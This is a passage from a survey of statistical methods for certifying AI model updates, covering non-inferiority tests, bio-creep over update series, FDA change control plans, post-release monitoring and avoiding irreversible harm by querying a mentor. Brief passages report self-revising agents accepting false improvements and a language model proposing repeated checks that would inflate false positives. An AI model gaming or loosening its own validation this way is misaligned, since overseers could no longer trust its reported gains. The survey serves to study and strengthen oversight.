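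*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes such a test for models that must not get worse on any of several slices. The test assumes that scores are bounded and that the test cases in each slice are drawn independently from the distribution the model will be used on.

### No harm detected and non-inferiority shown

Let D be the candidate's expected score minus the incumbent's, so that a negative D means the candidate is worse. Let D̂ be the difference measured on the test cases, σ its standard error and ε the margin. For a 5 per cent error rate and normally distributed errors, z is 1.645. Two release rules look alike but behave very differently:

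- No harm detected: release if D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε.
- Non-inferiority shown: release if D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε.

The no-harm rule blocks a candidate only if even an optimistic reading of the results puts it below the margin, while the non-inferiority rule releases a candidate only if even a pessimistic reading puts it above. A noisier test therefore makes release easier under the no-harm rule and harder under the non-inferiority rule. A team using the no-harm rule with no test data would release every candidate, because it would never detect harm.

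For example, suppose the candidate is worse by 0.20, the margin is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The no-harm rule releases this candidate with probability 0.56, and the non-inferiority rule releases it with probability 0.0008. With a standard error of 0.30, the no-harm rule would release it with probability 0.87.

Zhang and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation with 512 test cases per slice and a margin of 0.02. The candidate was worse by 0.022 on one slice and better by 0.08 on all the others. The table shows how often each rule released it in 20,000 trials.

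| Rule | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Measured loss within the margin | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Non-inferiority shown | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The no-harm rule gets worse with more slices because it divides its 5 per cent error rate among them. This limits false alarms about good candidates, but the rule then requires stronger evidence of harm in each slice. The figure of 99.7 per cent applies to a candidate only just beyond the margin, and the rule would almost always catch a loss of 0.10. With 32 slices, though, a slice would have to get worse by about 0.046, more than twice the margin, for the rule to have an even chance of blocking the release.

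### Why extra slices need no correction

The non-inferiority rule does not need stricter tests when there are more slices. Statisticians usually make each test stricter when they run many, because every additional test is another chance of a false positive, but here a candidate must pass the test on every slice to be released. If it is worse than the margin allows on any slice, it has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that slice's test, and so at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. This holds for any number of slices, even if their results are correlated.

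More slices make it harder for a good candidate to pass. When the simulated candidate was better by 0.01 on every slice, it passed the non-inferiority rule in 96 per cent of trials with one slice, 69 per cent with eight and 24 per cent with 32. With 2,048 cases per slice, it passed almost every time.

The 5 per cent limit applies to the chance of releasing a given harmful candidate, not to the share of releases that are harmful. Suppose a team tests 1,000 candidates on 32 slices of 512 cases each, and 900 are like the harmful candidate above and 100 are like the good one. About 23 harmful candidates and 24 good ones would pass, so about half of the releases would be harmful.

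### Why searching for a candidate does

Testing many candidates on the same data raises the chance of releasing a harmful one, because the team releases a model if any of them passes. If 100 harmful candidates each have an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, at least one passes with probability 99.4 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 harmful candidates, the uncorrected test led to a harmful release in 97.5 per cent of trials. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

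The team can keep the overall error rate at 5 per cent in several ways:

- Divide the 5 per cent among the candidates. With 100 candidates, each must pass at 0.05 per cent. This reduced harmful releases in the simulation to 3.0 per cent.
- Fix an order in advance, test each candidate at 5 per cent and stop at the first failure. A harmful candidate can then pass only if the first harmful one in the order does, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent.
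- Choose one candidate on separate development data, then test it once on fresh data.

If the chosen candidate fails, the team cannot adjust it and repeat the test on the same cases. To test again, the team needs new data or a testing plan designed from the start to allow repeated attempts.

The candidates can include blends of the old and new weights, which may keep some of an update's benefit without its harm. Zhang and colleagues constructed an update that would raise the average score by 0.115 but lower the score on one of eight slices by 0.06. Blending all the weights in the same proportion and testing the result raised the average by 0.013. Choosing separate proportions for two blocks of weights raised it by 0.048. They designed the example to favor separate proportions, so it doesn't show how often real networks behave this way.

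### The number of test cases

Let K be the number of slices, α the permitted chance of a harmful release and β the permitted chance of rejecting a good candidate. Let γ = D + ε be the distance between the candidate's true change and the limit, and W the width of the range in which the difference between two scores can lie. For a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores are bounded, it is enough to have

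n ≥ (W²/2γ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))²

cases in each slice. K appears only next to β, because adding slices affects the chance of accepting a good candidate but not the chance of releasing a harmful one.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so W = 2. Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, the margin is 0.02, α is 5 per cent and the team wants a 90 per cent chance of release. W²/2γ² is then 5,000, and the formula gives about 53,000 cases for one slice. For 32 slices it gives about 85,000 per slice, or 2.7 million in total. A candidate that was better by 0.02 on every slice would need a quarter as many cases.

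Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested small neural networks on a public set of handwritten digits. Each digit was a slice, with only 35 to 37 test cases. At that size, Hoeffding's inequality requires a measured improvement of about 0.38 to show that a slice has not lost more than 0.03. An incumbent that is right more than 90 per cent of the time cannot improve that much, so even a perfect candidate would fail the test. The test kept the incumbent in all ten runs, including five in which further training had raised average accuracy from 0.948 to 0.959.

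### Labelling only the disagreements

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variation, but an updated model often gives the same answers as the old one. If two models answer yes-or-no questions and disagree on 10 per cent of them, their scores are the same on the other 90 per cent. With the same margin and error rates, and no true change in accuracy, a normal approximation gives a test size of about 2,100 cases instead of 53,000. Only the 210 or so cases where the models disagree need to be labelled with the correct answer. If the models disagreed on 1 per cent, the same formula would give about 210 cases and two labels, but the approximation is unreliable with so few labels.

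In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) turns this into a complete procedure called DISCERN. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the disagreement rate ρ, so the procedure first runs both models on unlabelled requests and approves the candidate if ρ is clearly below the margin. Otherwise it requests labels for a sample of the disagreements. It uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, so the team can check the results continuously and stop as soon as they are clear. Balachandran proves that the number of labels needed grows like ρ²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, and that no valid procedure can improve on this rate.

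The experiments covered 785 pairs of old and new models. Most were simple classifiers on fixed features, and 70 were fine-tuned language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. DISCERN approved 56 per cent of the harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every sampled case. It also detected harm in an update that looked routine. Compressing a classifier's weights by halving their rank lowered accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points, whereas storing them at lower precision hardly affected it.

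DISCERN can also give a separate verdict for each slice. The team then does need to divide the error rate among the slices, because any one of the verdicts could be wrong by itself.

The guarantee is lost if the choice of which cases to label depends on whether the answer was bad, as when a team labels mainly the cases users complain about. In simulations where the data drifted in bursts, the intervals missed the average change in performance 15.9 per cent of the time instead of the permitted 5. Using only a recent window of data reduced this to 6.5 per cent. The main guarantee also requires identical answers to have the same score and does not cover open-ended text scored by a judge.

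### Cases newly broken by an update

An update can be non-inferior on every slice and still break cases that used to work. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for negative flips in real updates of open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 gave the benchmark's answer, the blue whale, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In each of five updates, the new version failed at least 8 per cent of the problems that the old version had solved in HumanEval, a programming benchmark (the old versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new ones failed 10 to 17 of these). The models answered each problem once and without extended reasoning, so the figures may not apply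 when the models are used differently.

Negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories to a classifier, according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). A common remedy is to train the new model to imitate the old one. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a version by Xie and colleagues that starts with a strict limit on the negative flip rate, which can be zero, and relaxes it into a training penalty. The penalty makes negative flips less likely but does not guarantee the limit.

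A developer can test the limit directly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an update breaks at most 1 per cent of the cases that the incumbent gets right, the developer needs to test 299 such cases without a failure. No sample can prove that the update breaks none, unless it includes every case the model will ever receive.

Another option is to keep both models and send risky cases to the old one. Sheng and Lu tested whether a model's confidence, or measures of how much the update changed its behaviour, could identify these cases. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in the probabilities of the output text helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No measure was best for every task and update, so they present the fallback only as a proof of concept.

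### A region in which every update is safe

Testing each candidate takes time and data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose certifying a whole region of parameter settings in advance, so that any update that stays inside it is safe for a chosen task. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call this a locally invariant domain. It contains the current parameters, and every setting in it keeps the expected error on the chosen task below a fixed limit. In its simplest form the region is a box, which their method finds and uses as follows:

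1. Give each parameter an interval around its current value.
2. For every example of the task, compute the range of outputs that parameters in the box could produce. Count the example as correct only if the right answer wins in the worst case.
3. Enlarge the box as far as possible while keeping this worst-case accuracy above the required level.
4. After any later update, move each parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest value inside.

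Suppose a classifier outputs yes if w₁ + w₂ is positive, and the box contains all settings with w₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and w₂ between −0.6 and −0.4. The sum is then between 0.3 and 0.7, so the output is yes for every setting in the box. In a network with several layers, the range of outputs from one layer becomes the range of inputs to the next. To protect several tasks, the method computes a box for each and keeps their overlap.

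The calculation covers every setting in the box, but only a sample of the task's cases. With 1,000 held-out cases and 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the worst-case error. To guarantee an error below 10 per cent, the worst-case error on those cases must be at most 6.1 per cent. The held-out cases must not be used to choose the box.

The guarantee holds for any training data and any update algorithm, but it does not ensure that the model can learn anything new. In one experiment, a small network that had learned two handwritten digits had to learn two more and distinguish all four. Its accuracy on the new digits was only 0.20 when its parameters had to stay in an ordinary box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues raised this to 0.73 by using some data from the new task to decide which parameters the box should allow to move. Training on two tasks and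 computing the box took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

Updates to deep networks are harder to certify. The calculated ranges get looser with each layer, so the box may leave the early layers almost no room to change. For an 18-layer image network, the experiments therefore certified updates only to the final classifier. For hate speech and sentiment in several languages, they certified updates to a single layer on top of frozen text representations from language models. These experiments do not show that the method could certify an update to all the weights of a large language model.

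### Declaring where behaviour may change

A developer may want to change a model's answers to medical questions and leave its legal answers alone. A limit on the total number of changed answers cannot enforce this, because a useful update is supposed to change some of them. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes that before training, the developer declare a "declared change envelope", the region of inputs where answers may change. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would reveal any later alteration, so that the region cannot be secretly redrawn to fit the changes the update made. The region must also be fairly small, since a declaration that covered all inputs would permit any change.

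Among requests outside the region, leakage is the share on which the candidate's decision differs from the incumbent's. The developer can measure it by running both models, without needing correct answers. If leakage were 2 per cent or more, the chance of seeing no change in 149 requests would be less than 5 per cent. A test that lets the developer check the results continuously needs 172 requests if no decisions change, and a median of about 1,070 if true leakage is 1 per cent. Continuous checking requires a test designed for it, because in simulations, recomputing an ordinary 95 per cent bound after every five requests wrongly certified 33 per cent of updates with leakage of exactly 2 per cent.

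Usama and Qadir tested updates on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains. The "policy" update below taught models to label science and technology news as business. Training for the "anchored" versions added a penalty for departing from the incumbent's answer probabilities on separate unlabelled questions in the same format.

| Model and update | Changed decisions inside the declared region | Leakage | Leakage when anchored |
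|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, medical | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 7B, legal | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen 7B, policy | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 8B, medical | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B, legal | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 8B, policy | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the changes made by the ordinary updates were outside the region, and accuracy often didn't reveal them because corrections offset new errors. Qwen's medical update corrected about 4.4 per cent of decisions outside the region and made about 3.3 per cent wrong, so accuracy there rose by 1.1 percentage points although 7.7 per cent of decisions had switched between right and wrong. The policy update leaked partly because business was always option C and science and technology always option D in the training questions, so the models learned to prefer C to D on other subjects too. Shuffling the options reduced Qwen's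 leakage from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent.

None of the ordinary updates in the table could be shown to leak less than 5 per cent. With a suitable anchoring strength, all six could be shown to do so, using between 200 and 1,750 unlabelled questions. The result held on a separate set of questions when Usama and Qadir retrained the models with new random seeds. Anchoring kept the large policy change but reduced Qwen's small medical gain from 2.8 percentage points to between 1.5 and 2.2. Anchored updates to a third model, Mistral 7B, did not reliably meet the 5 per cent limit.

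An update with a certificate of low leakage can still be unsafe. The certificate does not cover the quality of the changes inside the region, and it counts improvements outside the region as leakage. Average leakage, like regret, can also hide a large change in one slice of the inputs. With anchoring, one update that taught Qwen false facts about certain people and things had a leakage of only 5.3 per cent, but it changed about 90 per cent of the answers to similar questions about other people and things.

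The method also requires an unchanged model to make the same decisions each time it runs, but changing the batch size slightly alters the rounding in the model's calculations. This changed fewer than 1 per cent of Qwen's and Llama's multiple-choice answers. In open-ended chat, where small differences can grow over a long response, it changed the substance of 21 per cent of Qwen's responses and 11 per cent of Llama's, as judged by another language model. The method could not certify any chat update, even with a leakage limit of 10 per cent.

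## Error control over a long series of updates

A team that updates its model every week runs a release test about fifty times a year. Even if every test is sound, an error risk that is acceptable for one test can add up over the series.

A non-inferiority margin can let small losses accumulate. If each version may lose 0.01 against its predecessor, twenty updates can lower accuracy from 0.90 to 0.70 without a single mistaken test result. Larger tests don't prevent this. If each candidate is worse by 0.005 and the standard error is 0.001, candidates correctly pass more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and forty such updates also lose 0.20. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it was compared with.

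Errors also arise by chance. If a team runs independent tests on a hundred harmful candidates at the 5 per cent level, at least one candidate will almost certainly pass, even with fresh data for every test.

### Comparing with the baseline or with the incumbent

In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting companies update AI-based medical software under a procedure it had approved in advance. Until then it had approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examine what such a procedure would need. They let the company propose any change, including harmful ones, and assume that the patient population and the source of data stay constant.

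The simulated models answer yes-or-no questions and are scored on sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the model identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it that the model clears. A candidate is an acceptable replacement for another model if neither score is more than 0.05 lower and at least one is higher.

Two simple policies test for this at the 5 per cent level. "Baseline" compares every candidate with the original model, which limits how far the model can fall below its starting point but allows later updates to undo earlier gains. "Reset" compares each candidate with the incumbent, which protects recent gains but allows bio-creep. Bio-creep can occur even if every update must raise one score. If one update lowers sensitivity by 0.025 and raises specificity by 0.0125, and the next lowers specificity by 0.025 and raises sensitivity by 0.0125, both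 scores end up 0.0125 lower.

### Spending an error budget

Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new model is not an acceptable replacement for every model approved before it. They define two kinds of error rate over a sliding window of recent time points:

- The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals in the window.
- The bad approval and benchmark ratios allow more errors when the model is really improving. A benchmark is an approved model that has also passed a test for being better than the previous benchmark. One ratio divides the expected number of bad approvals by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and the other does the same for false benchmarks.

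With a limit of 0.2 on the first ratio, a company with no new benchmarks is allowed 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window, and a company with two new benchmarks is allowed 0.6. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit, because a company could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two models.

To control the count, the policy treats the permitted error as a budget:

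1. Give each candidate a share of the budget, which sets the significance level of its tests.
2. Compare the candidate with every approved model, from the oldest to the newest, and stop at the first failure.
3. Approve the candidate only if it passes every comparison.
4. Return its share to the budget once its tests have left the window.

Small losses do not accumulate, because the best earlier model stays on the long list of models each candidate is compared with. As with slices, the extra comparisons do not use more of the error budget. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 and the window was 15 time points, so equal shares would mean testing each candidate at a level of about 1.25 per cent. That share also had to cover repeated tests of the same candidate, which could wait several time points for approval while data accumulated.

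Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the proposed models traded off the two scores so that both gradually declined over 200 time points. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 time points, then alternately declined for ten and improved for ten. The table shows the highest average number of bad approvals in any window and the final sensitivity.

| Policy | Gradual decline: bad approvals | Gradual decline: sensitivity | Alternating: bad approvals | Alternating: sensitivity |
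|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the baseline | 0.06 | 0.779 | 6.30 | 0.749 |
| Compare with the incumbent | 1.18 | 0.715 | 0.02 | 0.801 |
| Control the count | 0 | 0.778 | 0 | 0.799 |
| Control the ratios | 0 | 0.777 | 0 | 0.799 |

Each simple policy failed in one of the simulations, while the controlled policies did well in both. Specificity followed the same pattern. A company confident about the kind of proposals it will make could use the simple policy that suits them, but the controlled policies protect it if its expectation is wrong.

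Error control slows improvement. In a third simulation, the company retrained a model on growing data for 40 time points. Average sensitivity was 0.922 when it accepted every update, 0.840 when it required candidates to pass a comparison with the current model, and 0.825 under either controlled policy. All the policies ended with a sensitivity of at least 0.95, so the loss was temporary, but patients would have had a less accurate test in the meantime.

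The budget also limits errors only within each window. Over 200 time points, a budget of 0.2 per window allows up to about 2.5 bad approvals in expectation. With an unlimited window, the budget would never be restored, and the policy would eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues conclude that their policies cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss of performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

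The assumption of a constant population matters a great deal. In another simulation, patients changed over time and the proposed models were worse than the incumbent on average. The policies still controlled errors as long as the same model stayed better. When the two models alternated as the better one, the policy that controls the count approved candidates that looked good at the time. Final sensitivity under that policy was 0.633, compared with 0.773 for never updating, and average sensitivity over the run was also lower.

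### Using the same test cases again

These policies test each candidate on data collected after the company has proposed it. Labelled data can be expensive, so a team may want to reuse one test set for many updates. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) explains that this is risky because each result gives the developer information about the test cases, and later candidates can come to depend on them.

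The team can limit this by telling the developer only whether each candidate passed. The developer's possible choices then form a tree, with one first candidate, two possible second candidates (one for each verdict), four possible third candidates and so on. Five tests involve at most 31 possible candidates, and ten involve at most 1,023. Dividing an error rate of 5 per cent equally among them gives 0.16 per cent per candidate for five tests and 0.005 per cent for ten. This division is valid but makes each test very strict. The paper develops less strict procedures for small test sets, and notes that successive versions tend to be highly correlated because they share training data and methods.

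*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that revise themselves and check the results on a benchmark they have used before. Its method, REUSE, ensures with a chosen probability that every accepted change is a real improvement on the underlying distribution of tasks. In experiments, up to 20.7 per cent of the changes accepted by other methods were false improvements, compared with none for REUSE. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. As with other release tests, its guarantee covers only the quality it measures.

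### A limit for the whole lifetime

In their October 2026 preprint *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang give a limit on false positives that covers an unlimited number of updates. They consider agents that analyse data and decide whether an effect is real, for example whether a new product feature increases sales, so a false positive is a claim that an effect exists when it does not. They cite an agent whose estimated false positive rate on one benchmark rose from 0.082 to 0.780 after one update, when its developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

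Their procedure, continual validation, has four steps:

1. Freeze the candidate, including its model, prompts, tools and decision rules.
2. Simulate new datasets in which the effect is absent, under a range of scenarios.
3. Run the candidate on them and calculate an upper confidence limit for its false positive rate in each scenario.
4. Release the candidate only if every limit is at most 4.52 per cent. Otherwise keep the incumbent.

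The confidence limits get stricter with each update. In the experiments, the permitted chance of ever releasing a version with a rate above 4.52 per cent was 0.5 per cent. One-fifth of this covered errors in a standard analysis that the method uses for comparison. For update r, the chance that a limit is wrong could be at most

δᵣ = 6 × 0.004/(π²r²), or about 0.0024/r².

These shares add up to 0.004 over infinitely many updates, so the budget never runs out. The threshold is slightly below 5 per cent so that the false positive rate of every decision stays within 5 per cent even after allowing for the 0.5 per cent risk. Bio-creep cannot occur in this rate, because the threshold is the same for every version. A candidate also cannot overfit to the test cases, because the validator freezes it before creating them.

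Stricter limits require more data, but the increase is modest. For a candidate whose true rate is one percentage point below the threshold, the theorem requires about 24,000 datasets per scenario at the first update and 58,000 at the hundredth. Simulation can supply this many, but patients or paid labellers may not. If a team divided a 5 per cent lifetime error rate in the same way across ordinary release tests, the hundredth test would need about four times as many cases as a single test at 5 per cent.

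Sun and colleagues tested one agent that decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance, and another that decides whether to launch product features. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, proposed one update per round for ten rounds. For each rule, the table shows the share of 20 runs in which it released at least one version with a false positive rate above 5 per cent.

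| Release rule | Drug agent | Product agent |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 60% |
| Release if the agent detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Test on the same simulated studies every time | 20% | 0% |
| Choose from settings tested before the first update | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

The second rule shows that a test for improvement is not enough, because an agent can detect more real effects by claiming effects more often. One version released under this rule had a false positive rate of 0.817. Choosing from settings tested in advance was safe but excluded any new decision rule. This approach achieved 52 per cent of the detection power of an ideal release rule for the drug agent and 80 per cent for the product agent, while continual validation achieved 82 and 96 per cent. Twenty runs are too few to confirm a limit of 0.5 per cent, so support for that limit comes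 from the proof.

The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. Of 690 other scenarios for the drug agent, at least 666 had estimated false positive rates of 5 per cent or less, and the highest rate was 5.8 per cent. The proof also assumes that a version cannot distinguish simulated studies from real ones. Continual validation alone does not stop an update from missing more real effects, so preventing that requires another test.

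### Monitoring a released model

A candidate can pass every test and still get worse after release because the data change, so the developer needs to keep checking the model's error rate. But ordinary statistical tests are valid only for a single check at a time fixed in advance. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, the language model proposed checking a 14-day product experiment every day instead of once at the end, which would have raised the false positive rate to 0.17.

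Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the model with a confidence sequence, the tool that DISCERN uses for continuous checking. Before release, the developer calculates an upper limit for the model's expected loss from held-out cases. After release, the developer updates a lower limit whenever the correct answer for a new case arrives. An alarm goes off if

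lower limit since release > upper limit before release + tolerance.

For example, if the measured error rate before release is 10 per cent, its upper limit is 12.5 per cent and the tolerance is 5 points, the alarm goes off once the lower limit on the error rate after release exceeds 17.5 per cent. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, which the developer chooses. This guarantee requires bounded losses and independent cases, but the distribution of cases may keep changing.

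The method raises no alarm when a change in the data does little harm. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas altered the images in several ways and set the tolerance at 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although that change would probably confuse people the least. A detector that reacted to any change would have raised alarms for the other alterations too.

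The method limits false alarms but not the time it takes to detect real harm. When the data drift, it tracks the average loss since release, so a long good period can hide a recent failure. Suppose the model in the example has an error rate of 10 per cent for 10,000 cases, and the rate then jumps to 30 per cent. The average reaches 17.5 per cent only after another 6,000 cases, by which time the model has made about 1,200 extra errors.

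To react sooner, the developer can start a new test at every case and raise the alarm when any of these tests does. False alarms will then happen eventually, but Podkopaev and Ramdas cite Gary Lorden's result that the average time before one is at least 1/δ cases. With δ = 0.0001, this is at least 10,000 cases. The table gives rough detection delays for this setting, based on Hoeffding's inequality and assuming no tolerance and a known error rate before the change.

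| Rise in the error rate | Cases before the alarm | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 115 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 460 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 11,500 | 230 |

A small deterioration takes longer to detect than a large one, so it can cause more total harm before anyone notices. Methods that adapt to the variance of the losses need fewer cases to detect a change, but they still take longer to detect smaller changes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected detection delay of its method depends inversely on the size of the increase in loss.

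Waiting for correct answers adds to the delay. If a model predicts 28-day survival for 100 patients a day, it will make 2,800 predictions after a change before the developer has the full outcome for any of them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect harmful changes sooner by supplementing scarce correct answers with machine predictions, without exceeding the permitted rate of false alarms.

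After an alarm, the developer can roll back to the previous version. This limits further harm if the update caused the problem, but it cannot correct errors already made. Rolling back may not help if the cases have become harder for every version, and it may make matters worse if the old version is even more outdated. The developer can check this by running the old version in the background on the same cases and monitoring the difference between the two losses. This takes extra computation and works only if the correct answer does not depend on which model's output people saw.

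### Predetermined change control plans

The FDA now has a formal procedure for planned updates. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August of that year, recommends that a company describe three things when it applies to market an AI-enabled device:

- the changes it plans to make;
- how it will develop, test and introduce them;
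- their expected benefits and risks.

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make these changes without a new submission for each one. The recommendations are not legally binding, and a company may propose another approach that complies with the law.

*Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) describes an earlier version from December 2024, which had the same three parts. That version recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, which generally have to stay within the device's intended use. The company must set out how it will collect data, when it will retrain the model, what results each change must achieve, and how it will inform users. The test data should be independent of the training data and come from several sites. A company that departs from an authorised plan without permission risks enforcement action.

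These requirements address some of the problems above. Limiting the number of changes shortens the series. The company must also compare each changed version of the device with the original and assess the cumulative effect of all the changes, which makes bio-creep easier to notice. However, comparing with the original has the same weakness as Feng and colleagues' Baseline policy, because a later change could undo an earlier gain and still pass.

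None of the elements that Baumhardt lists limits the total chance of a harmful update over a device's lifetime. A company may retest a change that failed for a reason the company can resolve. A harmful change with a 5 per cent chance of passing each independent test has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three. The plan can include monitoring after release, but this has the delays described above. Sun and colleagues suggest that continual validation could provide a statistical basis for such plans, although a developer would need realistic simulations of the device's patients.

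The FDA is also considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. In a discussion paper published on 18 August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterwards. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), dated 20 October, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, so it does not change the rules for planned updates. These devices can change through their prompts and safeguards as well as their models, and many rely on another company's model. Manufacturers may need to monitor that underlying model too, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

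Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. Doing so could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but more of the harmful ones would be detected only after they had made enough errors to trigger an alarm.

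## Harm that cannot be undone

Monitoring detects a harmful model only after it has made some errors, which is too late if one of them is irreversible. Regret bounds have a similar weakness because they assume that the loss from any single mistake is limited to a fixed amount, and that a learner can make up for any mistake by doing better later. If a mistake can be fatal, the learner needs another way to find out which actions are safe, such as asking someone who knows.

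### The recoverability premise

Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, in each round. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is only 0.001 per round. But the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent, and for 10,000 rounds it is about 0.005 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance of avoiding one for 1,000 rounds, the risk per round would have to be about 0.001 per cent.

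An average loss that tends to zero does not rule out irreversible harm. If the risk of a catastrophe in round t is 0.1/√t, the average risk per round tends to zero, as a no-regret guarantee requires. But the risks add up to about 6 over 1,000 rounds, so the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is about 0.2 per cent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that most online learning algorithms essentially try every behaviour and see what works, which would be unacceptable for a surgical robot. The exploration allowance of conservative bandits does not help, because later gains cannot make up for a trial that ends the run. Methods that allow no constraint violations rule out such trials, but they need a safe starting point or other prior knowledge of the constraint.

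A learner can also have low regret after causing irreversible harm, because regret usually compares it with the comparator on the inputs that the learner received. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The learner's first action leads either to Heaven, where the reward is high in every later round, or to Hell, where it is always low, and no later action can change this. In Hell, the learner has no further regret by the usual measure, since every action there is equally bad, but it loses almost everything compared with a separate run that went to Heaven. If nothing distinguishes the two actions beforehand, no algorithm can do better than choosing at random.

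### A product instead of a sum

Plaut, Zhu and Russell give the learner a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI system or a driver who can take over from an automated car. Each round works as follows:

1. The learner sees an input.
2. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action for that input and takes it.
3. The action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round if none has happened before.

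The learner never sees the payoff. In practice people can observe whether a catastrophe happened, but not how likely it was.

Multiplying the payoffs of all the rounds gives the overall probability of avoiding a catastrophe. Regret is therefore a difference between two products:

(mentor's payoff in round 1 × … × mentor's payoff in round T) − (learner's payoff in round 1 × … × learner's payoff in round T).

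If the mentor would avoid a catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the learner does so with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04. The aim is for the total regret, not just the average per round, to tend to zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the learner queries the mentor should also tend to zero, so it eventually needs little supervision.

The mentor does not have to be perfect, but the guarantee only makes the learner about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds, a learner with no regret has about the same chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no reliably safe mentor, it may be better not to build it.

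The learner also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that if the learner copies the mentor's action from a different input, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be almost as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. If the danger rises abruptly between those sizes, the measure of distance must treat the two spots as very different.

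### Why occasional questions are not enough

Even with this assumption, a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses two actions and inputs drawn uniformly from the range 0 to 1. It divides the range into f equal sections and tosses a coin for each section to decide which action is safe. The safe action has a payoff of 1. The other action's payoff is 1 at the edges of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the lowest value local generalization allows.

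The mentor's answer in one section gives the learner no information about any other. If the learner asks far fewer than f questions, it has to guess in most sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, L/(4f) on average, but there are many wrong guesses.

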